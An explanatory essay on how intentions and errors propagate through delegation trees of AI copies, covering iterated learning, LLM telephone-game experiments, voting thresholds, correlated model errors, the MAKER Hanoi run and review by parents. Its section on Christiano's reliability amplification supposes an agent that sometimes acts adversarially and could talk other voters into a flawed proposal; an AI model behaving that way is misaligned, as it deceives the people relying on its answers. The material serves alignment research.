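Moving messages towards the usual figure can even improve them. After nine handoffs in the budget example, b = 0.9 gives a smaller overall error than b = 1 if head office wants a change of less than about 3.5 million, and a larger one if it wants a bigger change. Monitoring could achieve what Marris and Mueller hoped if it moved each message towards what head office wanted, because errors would then fade while the intention survived. But monitors would have to learn that intention from something other than the garbled message, such as the original instruction.

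### Drifting towards what everyone expects

Among copies of one person, the "usual" message is whatever that person would expect before reading it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result about the effect of such expectations in a chain of learners, each of whom learns a language from the one before. A learner starts with a prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing any sentences. The learner then hears some sentences, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior and learn in the same way.

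After enough learners, the chance that the next one speaks a particular language equals that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with. Clearer transmission only delays this, as long as every language still has some chance of eventually changing into every other.

The same mathematics applies to two readings of a question. Suppose the root asks about "total cost", meaning mainly the harm to shopkeepers, while most copies would take it to mean money. Let e be the chance that a recipient mistakes the unusual reading for the usual one, and f the chance of the opposite mistake. After many handoffs, the fraction of recipients who hold the unusual reading approaches f / (e + f), and the influence of the original message is multiplied by 1 − e − f at each handoff.

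With e = 0.1 and f = 0.02, one handoff preserves the unusual reading 90% of the time and the usual one 98% of the time. After nine handoffs, a leaf shares the root's reading 43% of the time if the root meant the unusual one and 89% of the time if it meant the usual one. In a very long chain, a leaf would hold the unusual reading 17% of the time whatever the root meant. These error rates are consistent with identical Bayesian learners whose prior probability for the unusual reading is one in six.

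The theorem applies to copies of one person, since it assumes identical learners. Shared background protects messages that the copies would have expected anyway, but a single α does not distinguish these from surprising ones. This is a problem for a question-answering tree, because a question is often worth asking precisely when the person's first guess would be wrong.

There is a close connection with Marris and Mueller's equation. If the message is a number and both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, the learners' chain obeys that equation, with x measured from the value they all expect and

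b = V / (V + N).

V is the variance of the prior and N is the variance of the noise in each message. If V is nine times N, b is 0.9. In a long chain, the messages end up with exactly the same spread as the guesses the copies would make if they had received no message.

Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied this kind of reasoning to chains like Bartlett's, in which people reproduce something from memory. Two experiments, which they had described earlier in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, used simple stimuli that varied in one dimension. The results supported the idea that such chains reflect the biases of human memory. Bartlett's owl may have become a cat partly because a cat was the more familiar animal.

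The result has limits. If learners choose the most probable language instead of picking at random, the outcome also depends on how much information each passes on and how accurate it is. If nobody mistakes one message for another, the original lasts forever, as an exact question about a prime number would. The learners also learn only from each other, whereas a node that can look up a fact may correct a message that has drifted. Drifting towards the copies' shared expectation does no harm where that expectation is right.

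### Chains of one language model

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran Bartlett's experiment on six language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. A copy of a model received a text, wrote a new one from it and passed that to a fresh copy, fifty times in all. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers started with 20 human-written texts and ran each one five times for every combination of model and instruction, making 1,800 chains.

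Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line that predicted the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start. The slope corresponds to b^50 in Marris and Mueller's equation, so a slope of one half would mean a b of about 0.986 at each handoff. In every combination the slope was between −1 and 1, so repeating the process would move any text's value towards a fixed value, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The attraction was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing the text, the instruction that leaves the most freedom.

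Toxicity soon fell almost to zero, whatever the starting text. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. The convergence resembles what Griffiths and Kalish predict for identical learners, although Perez and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do. The experiment also shows that the result of one handoff is a poor predictor of the result of many. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after the first step, but much more toxic after nine.

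A text can keep its tone and length and still lose its facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested facts more directly by having a model translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, by the tenth round a bus was fined $50,000 instead of the driver. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth, a small car had received the money after hitting a rock, and the figure of 50,000 was one of the few original details left.

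Mohamed and colleagues used 150 passages from each of three collections and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge how much of the original information remained. The average change in this score ranged from −0.004 for a Llama model translating news through French to −0.040 for a Mistral model translating book passages through Thai. They describe these figures as losses per round, but −0.040 cannot be the average over all hundred rounds, because at that rate a score starting at 1 would reach zero after 25. The figures are therefore useful for ranking the chains but not for estimating α. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the damage.

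These models date from 2023 and 2024, and most were small. Current models probably lose much less. Even within Perez and colleagues' experiment, the larger Llama model and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than several of the others. The task also differs from work in a tree, which does not involve translating the same paragraph a hundred times. The losses in these chains come from rewriting, since software can forward a message unchanged. A tree still has to rewrite, because parents turn questions into subquestions and combine several answers into one.

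Mohamed and colleagues also compared chains of one model with chains in which each translation was randomly assigned to Llama or Mistral. The mixed chains did slightly worse than either model alone when translating through French, so using the same model at both ends of a handoff may help somewhat. Losses were much larger through Thai, and there the mixed chain did worse than Llama alone but better than Mistral alone, so replacing some of the Mistral copies with the more accurate Llama helped more than keeping all the copies the same.

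## Asking several copies and taking a vote

Copies of one person still make mistakes, but if the tree has labour to spare, several copies can answer each question and the majority answer is kept. Engineers have known since the 1950s that voting can make a reliable machine out of unreliable parts, provided each part works often enough and the parts do not all fail together.

### Von Neumann's threshold

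In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, printed in 1956), John von Neumann studied machines in which every part gives the wrong output with probability ε. In a long chain of such parts, errors build up until the final output is no better than a coin toss. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), von Neumann guessed that a remedy must exist because animal brains carry out long computations reliably with noisy components.

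The remedy was to build the machine three times, feed the same data to all three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The part that takes the vote also fails with probability ε, so the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the machine votes repeatedly and its parts fail with probability ε below 1/6, the error settles somewhat above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error of about 11%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to one half, and the output carries no information about the input.

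A useful machine also needs parts that combine different inputs, and one wrong input can make their output wrong. Von Neumann's general construction alternates these parts with votes, and it requires ε to be below 0.73%. With parts that fail 0.41% of the time, the final error is 2%. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites a later proof that tree-shaped circuits of three-input parts can compute reliably at any ε below 1/6, or about 17%.

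Von Neumann called the construction impractical because it roughly triples the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain. A calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. The lectures also describe multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of about 20,000 and treats the state of nearly all its wires as the message. Multiplexing increases the number of parts by a large factor, but that factor hardly depends on the length of the calculation. Both methods assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann acknowledged that real failures would depend on the state of the machine and on each other.

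### Three agents and an approval vote

Christiano applied the idea to AI in October 2016 and called it reliability amplification. In iterated amplification, if one failed call can ruin the result, an agent that makes ten calls to a weaker agent fails about ten times as often as the weaker agent. After several rounds, even a tiny probability of failure could grow to nearly 1.

Christiano worried about failures worse than slips, and considered an agent that behaves well with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts as an adversary. In his scheme for making its decisions safer, three runs of the agent talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each run then marks every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

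The vote fails if two of the three runs are bad, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². Exactly one run is bad with probability about 3ε. Choosing a proposal at random would then select the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single agent. The improvement therefore depends on how well the two good agents recognise a good proposal. If they choose the bad proposal one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. If they never choose it, the failure rate is about 3ε².

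In this best case, voting squares the error, which can more than offset a tenfold increase if the error is small enough. Suppose that building a stronger agent raises the error from ε to 10ε, and a vote among three such agents cuts it to 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². The error falls overall if ε was below 1/300. If good agents recognise each other's proposals only imperfectly, the vote divides the error by some constant instead. That constant has to exceed the factor by which building the stronger agent raises the error, and discussion leaves each agent less time to work on the problem. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the error would still fall overall.

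Voting also requires agents to be able to agree when many answers are acceptable. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents cannot recognize good answers that differ from their own, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1%. A tree would often have this problem, since three copies asked to compare two transit designs will not write the same report.

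The agents' abilities must also be roughly balanced. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the other two may talk them into its own proposal, or steer them towards whichever of their proposals has a flaw they can't see. On a long task, three good agents may start with different plans. Choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent's plan, and if that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue. The group therefore needs to develop a plan that any of its members could carry out.

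Voting also depends on the agent usually being right about the specific question it is asked. If it is wrong 60% of the time on some question, a majority of three independent runs is wrong 65% of the time. An agent can have a low average failure rate and still be usually wrong on some questions.

### The threshold for a tree

Suppose a node sends each of its s subquestions to three separate subtrees and accepts the answer that at least two of them return. Under the strictest combination rule, the node is right only if all s accepted answers are right and it makes no mistake of its own. If each subtree is wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, an accepted answer is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which is less than 3e². The probability that the node's answer is wrong is therefore at most

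ε + 3se².

The error stays bounded at every depth if some e satisfies e = ε + 3se². Subtrees that are wrong no more often than this e then produce a parent that is wrong no more often than e, and so on up to the root. The smaller solution is

e = [1 − √(1 − 12sε)] / (6s),

which exists only if ε is at most 1/(12s). For a span of ten, the threshold is 1/120, or 0.83%. A node error of 0.5% is below it, and the root's error settles near 0.6% however deep the tree is. The table uses the exact probabilities instead of the bound.

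| Handoffs | No voting, ε = 0.5% | Voting, ε = 0.5% | Voting, ε = 1% | Voting, ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 0.57% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.61% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| 5 | Practically 100% | 0.61% | 1.9% | 67% |
| 9 | Practically 100% | 0.61% | 2.8% | Practically 100% |
| 15 | Practically 100% | 0.61% | 88% | Practically 100% |

At a node error of 1%, slightly above the threshold, the tree still works well after nine handoffs but is nearly always wrong after fifteen. Someone who tested it only up to nine would see the error rising slowly and might not expect it to rise so sharply later.

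These figures assume that nobody makes a mistake in counting the votes. Software can count identical numbers, but if three copies each write a paragraph, another node has to judge which paragraphs agree. If that judgement also fails with probability ε, the bound becomes ε + s(ε + 3e²), and the threshold falls to 1/(12s(s + 1)). For a span of ten, it is about 0.08%, a tenth of what it was. (With three inputs per part, as in von Neumann's machines, the same formula gives 0.69%, close to his 0.73%.)

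The work triples with every handoff, as it did for von Neumann. Over nine handoffs it grows by a factor of 3⁹ = 19,683, so the billion leaves in Christiano's ten-level tree become about 20 trillion.

Voting in layers also wastes some of the votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report to three leads. If each worker is wrong 10% of the time and each lead passes up only the majority verdict of three workers, the final verdict is wrong 0.23% of the time. Counting all nine votes together would lower the error rate to 0.09%. The leads can avoid this by passing up the number of votes on each side instead of a verdict.

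### When copies make the same mistake

Three copies of one person do not fail independently. Suppose each estimates the cost of maintaining a tram line. If one types 15 instead of 50, the other two will outvote it. But if the person has never learned that clay soil pushes rails out of line, all three will leave out the same repairs and agree on a figure that is too low. The copies share the person's gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning, so a larger share of their errors will coincide than among different people of equal ability.

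Let λ, the common-cause share, be the fraction of errors that all copies make together when given the same question. A vote cannot remove these errors, so an accepted answer is now wrong with probability up to λe + 3e². The condition for a bounded error becomes

e = ε + sλe + 3se².

The equation has a solution only if sλ is below 1 and (1 − sλ)² is at least 12sε. With a span of ten and λ = 5%, the node error has to be below about 0.2%, a quarter of the threshold for independent errors. At λ = 10%, sλ reaches 1, so there is no solution however low the node error is. Adding voters doesn't help either, because it shrinks only the last term.

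Even this condition is too generous if the three subtrees split the question in the same way. They then contain the same subquestions at every level, and any shared mistake that one of those questions triggers occurs in all three. Votes lower in the tree have already removed most of the independent errors, so the errors that reach a higher vote are mostly shared, and λ rises towards the root. With a node error of 0.2% and λ = 5%, each distinct question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a shared mistake. A tree with three handoffs contains 1,111 distinct questions, including the root's, so it is wrong at least 10% of the time. With nine handoffs it is practically always wrong. To keep λ low near the root, the subtrees would have to approach the question in different ways.

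Shared mistakes do less damage when one path decides the answer. A chain of ten nodes, each with a node error of 0.5%, fails 4.9% of the time without voting. If the copies share half of their errors, voting can reduce this to about 2.5%.

Voting can also make a shared misreading worse. In the earlier example, where the root used "total cost" in an unusual sense, a leaf nine handoffs down shared the root's reading 43% of the time. If three leaves at the ends of separate chains voted on what the root meant, the majority would be right only 40% of the time. If a parent words a question badly, all three subtrees receive the same bad question.

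### How often language models err together

One can estimate λ for a language model by asking it the same questions twice. If errors are rare, λ is roughly the chance that the second answer is wrong when the first is wrong. With a span of ten, λ would have to be well below 10%.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) explains why accuracy alone does not predict how much voting helps. Imagine two models that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One has an 80% chance on every question, so a vote among three runs is right about 90% of the time, and a large enough vote is almost always right. The other always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, so voting leaves it at 80%. Liu proves that two answers per question can be enough to show that a vote among three runs will help. If the model is right more than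 half the time, a gain is guaranteed when pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

Current methods of sampling a model repeatedly leave many shared errors on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models, asking each question fifty times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the answer they agreed on was wrong. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every person who tried the question, even though each person wrote their own prompts.

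Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a smaller test, Ding shuffled the options, and the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions. A few of the questions may also have faulty answer keys. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but three Claude models from later generations showed a similar pattern. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those.

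Models can be even more consistent on other tasks. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation for the worst-served group of voters. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across samples are at least as common in larger models. A better model may therefore make fewer occasional errors without making correspondingly fewer repeated ones, which voting can't fix.

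Using different models might reduce λ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349.

| Collection | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models err | Rate expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

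Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures. These percentages show how often two wrong models would vote for the same answer. They are not estimates of λ, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, which leaves out how often a second model would have been right.

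*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to choose it.

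Another way to describe shared errors is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are worth only about ten. The paper also proves that unlimited voting still reaches the truth if shared causes never push the voters below even odds of being right. An error floor remains only for cases in which they do.

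It is hard to get copies of a model to think differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt to win a mathematics competition by giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards from the answer. Varying the strategies did not help, and the choice of model mattered much more.

Most of these measurements use questions that the models often get wrong. A well-designed tree would give its nodes easier questions, and a larger share of the remaining errors might be random slips. The best-known test of voting on very easy steps supports this idea.

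### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

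MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The copy replies with its move and the new position, which software passes to the next copy.

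Several copies work on each move, and the system keeps asking until one reply has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this rule first-to-ahead-by-k. To see how well it works, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same rival, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply k ahead has a mirror image in which every vote is reversed and the wrong reply wins. The original sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right reply therefore wins with probability

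1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The chance of getting all T moves of a puzzle right is this probability raised to the power T. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and the expected number of votes.

| Error per vote | Lead needed, k | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10.5 million |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead one vote larger. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of model calls in general, if the samples at each step are independent and the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

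Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of moves and estimated what the run would cost with each model. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training for long reasoning, would save thousands of dollars over the other commercial models. It made errors on the order of one move in a thousand. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but they found its hosting service less reliable. With k = 3, the run needed at least 3.1 million calls, and almost all of its cost came from the first three votes on each move.

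The system also discarded suspicious replies, meaning any in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), without trying to repair them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and was arguing in circles. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves. This had been happening much more often than it would if the errors were independent.

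MAKER solved the puzzle without a single error. One move needed eighteen votes. The right reply was to move disk 2, but several copies overlooked that disk and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which lay underneath disk 2. The right reply eventually took the lead, and extra votes collected afterwards widened it. If the model had misread that position more often than not, more voting would have made the wrong move more likely to win, and that one error would have spoiled the run.

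The method takes much less computation than tripling whole subtrees because MAKER settles each move before starting the next and never repeats the work that follows. If the same approach were possible in a tree with 1.1 billion nodes, a node error of 0.5% and independent errors, a lead of five votes at every node would give a better than 99% chance of a perfect result. This would take about five times the computation of a single tree, compared with 19,683 times for tripling at every handoff. But the copies at each node would have to agree on how to split the question as well as on the answer.

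### What the puzzle leaves untested

Meyerson and colleagues fixed the division into moves in advance and gave every copy the strategy, so MAKER's copies didn't have to divide the task themselves. They wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, separately from whether they could devise one. They also acknowledged that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle.

Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so software could count identical replies. The position of the disks contained everything the next copy needed, so no copy had to guess what an earlier one had meant or condense a long report. This design kept the fidelity of the messages at almost 1. The experiment is therefore evidence that voting can control node errors, but not that it can restore a lost intention.

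The evidence on shared errors is encouraging but narrow. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would have only about ten errors, so a λ of up to roughly 25% could still have produced no overlap. The full run is stronger evidence, but only for steps as uniform as the moves in this puzzle. Where errors coincide more often, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

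An appendix describes a smaller experiment that looks more like a question-answering tree. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini split a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, then split those problems in turn, to a maximum depth of five. Other copies voted on which split to use and which answer to accept. Accuracy rose with the number of votes needed to win, until the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, better than a single copy in both cases. Multiplication has one exact answer and well-known ways to divide the work, but three copies comparing two transit designs would have neither, and they would first have to agree on which costs to ask about.

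## Checking answers and passing the original question down

Voting cannot fix a badly worded question, because only someone who knows its purpose can fix it. The parent can review the answer that comes back, or send more of the purpose down with the question.

### Review by the parent

If the parent catches and repairs a share q of the faults at a handoff, the loss there shrinks from 1 − α to (1 − α)(1 − q), so fidelity becomes

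1 − (1 − α)(1 − q).

With α = 0.9 and q = 0.8, fidelity rises to 0.98, and nine handoffs keep 0.83 of the root's intention instead of 0.39.

| Share of faults repaired, q | Fidelity per handoff | Intention surviving nine handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 0.995 | 96% |

Review takes far less work than voting, which multiplied the work by 19,683 because it tripled every subtree. If the parent catches 80% of faults and asks the question again once for each, fidelity reaches 0.972 instead of 0.98, because the second attempt can fail too. Only 8% of subtrees have to run twice, and 1.08⁹ is about 2, so a tree with nine handoffs takes about twice the work, plus the time spent reviewing.

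Several things keep q well below 1. The parent knows why it asked, but often lacks the facts behind the answer. In the transit example, the root would object to a cost comparison that ignored the shopkeepers, but it learns only that design A is somewhat more expensive overall, not what the comparison included. The root could find out by reading the four findings underneath, but it delegated the question to avoid reading everything.

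A parent may also be wrong about the purpose. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that superiors do not always notice when their own picture of a situation is distorted, and they don't correct what they don't notice. A parent that misread its own question will approve answers that fit the misreading and may reject correct ones. Only a node further up can catch this, by looking at what the parent returns.

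Copies of one person also share blind spots, which extra checking does not remove. If a parent missed the same 30% of faults on every check, fidelity could not rise above 0.97, and at most 76% of the intention would remain after nine handoffs.

Finally, reviewers sometimes spoil good work. If review damages a share m of what was right, fidelity becomes

α(1 − m) + (1 − α)q.

With α = 0.9, q = 0.8 and m = 5%, review gives 0.935 per handoff, and only 55% survives nine handoffs. Review does harm once m exceeds (1 − α)q / α, which is about 9% here. This limit falls as the answers improve, reaching 0.8% at α = 0.99, because there are far fewer faults to repair and slightly more good work to damage.

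### When sending work back makes it worse

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents does better when its manager can reject work. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports about gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. In the hierarchical teams, the manager could order any worker to revise, up to twice per report. In the flat teams, the manager could only comment.

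One team of each kind wrote a report on each of 43 laptops. The researchers assigned five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the roles at random and kept the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The same five models graded every report from 1 to 5, and software checked the specifications.

The flat teams' reports scored slightly higher, averaging 4.72 for usefulness against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams, with a lead of about a tenth of a point for clarity. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens.

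Drafts from the hierarchical teams show that the problem arose during revision. The writer's first draft did not differ significantly from the flat team's report in length, vocabulary or the number of hedging words such as "may" and "could". When the manager asked for a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added about two hedges per thousand words. In the 11 runs where the manager did not ask for a revision, the hierarchical reports did no worse than the flat ones.

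Each order to revise was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, but managers probably sent back weaker drafts more often, which would explain some of the drop. Excluding three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision also halves the figure. Comparing drafts gives better evidence because it follows the same report before and after revision, but it can't show whether the extra hedges were evasive or more honest about uncertainty.

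The grades should also be treated with caution because the five models often disagreed. Leaving out certain graders weakens the clarity result but not the usefulness result. Two people who compared the reports on 20 laptops chose the flat team's version in 21 of the 39 cases where they had a preference, which is close to an even split. The teams differed in more than the manager's authority, since the hierarchical manager read the whole record after each step and the flat manager read only the latest output.

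Agachan and colleagues conclude that the power to send work back improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the claim about verification less well, because the managers had almost nothing to correct: a stricter check found every specification right in 85 of the 86 reports. The paper's advice to let a failed check or a missing section trigger a revision is sensible, and it fits Ouchi's finding that control based on measured output passes through a hierarchy with less loss.

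A parent in a question-answering tree may have an advantage over these managers because it knows why it asked its question. The laptop manager knew no more than the writer about what the reader wanted. Feedback such as "You left out the shops" tells a copy specifically what to fix, and the experiment did not test that kind of feedback.

### A second chain of command

Organisations can also reduce control loss by giving a message more than one route. Martin Evans's *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) used Williamson's model to simulate three ways of doing this in organisations with 3 to 11 levels. One was the dual hierarchy, an idea from a 1975 article by P. B. Evans, in which a second chain of command runs alongside the first. For example, a factory's accountant may report to a regional finance director as well as to the factory manager, so head office hears about the factory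 from two people.

The other two were mentoring, in which a senior person guides a junior one, and stronger ties between superiors and their direct subordinates. A superior may build a close working relationship with some subordinates, and management researchers call such a group a cadre. Martin Evans also examined what happens when control weakens from one level to the next.

The best remedies were dual hierarchies and cadres for small organisations and those with high staff turnover, and mentoring and cadres for large organisations and those with low turnover. Evans concluded that control has to be high throughout the organisation when one unit's work feeds into another's. This agrees with the strict combination rule for question trees, under which one bad subanswer can spoil the result.

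A tree of copies fits neither group well. It may be enormous, but its turnover is extreme because each node answers one question and disappears, which leaves no time for mentoring. A second channel doesn't require long acquaintance, and copies of one person may start with some of the mutual understanding that a cadre takes years to build. These are guesses from an analogy, though, and the simulations also rely on Williamson's assumption that losses multiply.

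With the same number of managers, two chains deliver a message more reliably if they meet at every level than if they meet only at the bottom. Suppose each handoff loses a message with probability 10%, independently, and anyone who receives an intact copy can recognise it. Over nine handoffs, one chain delivers the message 39% of the time, and two chains that meet only at the bottom deliver it 62% of the time. If the two managers at each level compare notes before passing the message on, it is lost only when both handoffs at the same level fail, so it arrives 0.99⁹ = 91% of the time.

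The gain is smaller if a garbled message looks as convincing as an intact one. Two people who hold different versions know that something is wrong, but not which version is right. They need a third version or a way to ask the sender.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that channels outside the chain of command make a manager less dependent on any one subordinate. But managers have to maintain those channels, and some information must still travel up and down the chain. People in a large group also have to find out whom to ask about what. A tree of 1.1 billion copies has about 6 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs, so being free to talk to anyone is of little use without a good directory.

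### Strong HCH and pointers

Christiano later described strong HCH, a version in which copies can keep exchanging messages after the first answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up hard questions, explains how such a tree might work if each person has 15 minutes.

One tool is the pointer, which lets a parent ask for a summary of a book without copying the book into the message. The recipient may open the book a page at a time or pass the pointer on unopened, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts matter.

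Pointers can also lead to other copies. A parent that gets a puzzling answer can send a follow-up question to the copy that gave it, and that copy still has its earlier work. With real people, a different worker would have to continue from the written record, without anything the first worker had failed to write down. Trees of AI models have an advantage over trees of people here because software can restore the exact text a model was working from.

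A copy can also send questions up the tree. In Ought's example, a copy that doesn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful can ask its parent or work out the answer from the questions above its own.

The simplest extra channel is a verbatim copy of the root's question attached to every subquestion. In the earlier "total cost" example, each retelling had a 10% chance of losing the root's unusual reading, and only 43% of leaves shared that reading after nine handoffs. If each leaf could instead read the root's own words, with the same 10% chance of misreading them, 90% would share that reading at any depth.

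The original question may not mean much to someone who has to find the price of steel at a leaf, and they must still work out how this narrow task bears on the broad question. They could read every question between the root and the leaf, but at a minute each, nine questions would take more than half of a 15-minute slot.

Pointers let whoever answers a leaf question open only the context they need, but they have to suspect that they need something. A pointer to supplier B's full offer would have helped the forgetful person in the earlier example only if they had thought on Tuesday to check when the price expired.

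Ought also considers failures that nobody can see from inside one node. The mismatched tunnel estimates in the earlier example were a failure of this kind. Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data for other copies to inspect. An inspector who compared the two branches could spot the mismatch. But each inspector still sees only a small part of a large tree, and Ought warns that inspecting the tree may be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

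Ought also suggests keeping every node's work open to later changes. If someone rewords a subquestion after an answer has come back, the system marks the work below it as out of date and has copies revise it. A bad question then doesn't permanently determine the result, as long as somebody eventually notices it.

### A message that every branch carries

The formula α^d follows one path from the root to a leaf. A message that goes down every path can survive in the tree as a whole even after each single path has almost forgotten it. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, worked out when this happens. (William Evans, the first of the four, is not the Evans of the 1984 simulations.)

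In the model, the root holds one bit, a yes or a no chosen at random. It sends the bit to its s children, each child sends the bit it received to s children of its own, and so on. Each transmission flips the bit with probability p, independently of the others. An observer looks at all the nodes on a distant level and tries to guess the root's bit. Biologists use the same model to infer an ancestor's traits from those of its living descendants.

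Flipping a bit with probability p has the same effect as replacing it with a fair coin toss with probability 2p and otherwise passing it on intact. The probability that the root's bit reaches a leaf d handoffs down without being replaced is therefore (1 − 2p)^d, which shrinks towards zero as d grows. With p = 0.1, a leaf after nine handoffs has the right bit 57% of the time, little better than chance.

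But a tree with a span of ten has a billion such leaves. About 13% of them, or 134 million, still have a link to the root and therefore agree with it. The rest act roughly like coin tosses, and a billion independent tosses typically produce an imbalance of about 32,000 between yes and no. The root's bit easily stands out. In general, the linked leaves number [s(1 − 2p)]^d, while the typical imbalance from independent tosses is (√s)^d. The signal outgrows the noise if

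s(1 − 2p)² > 1.

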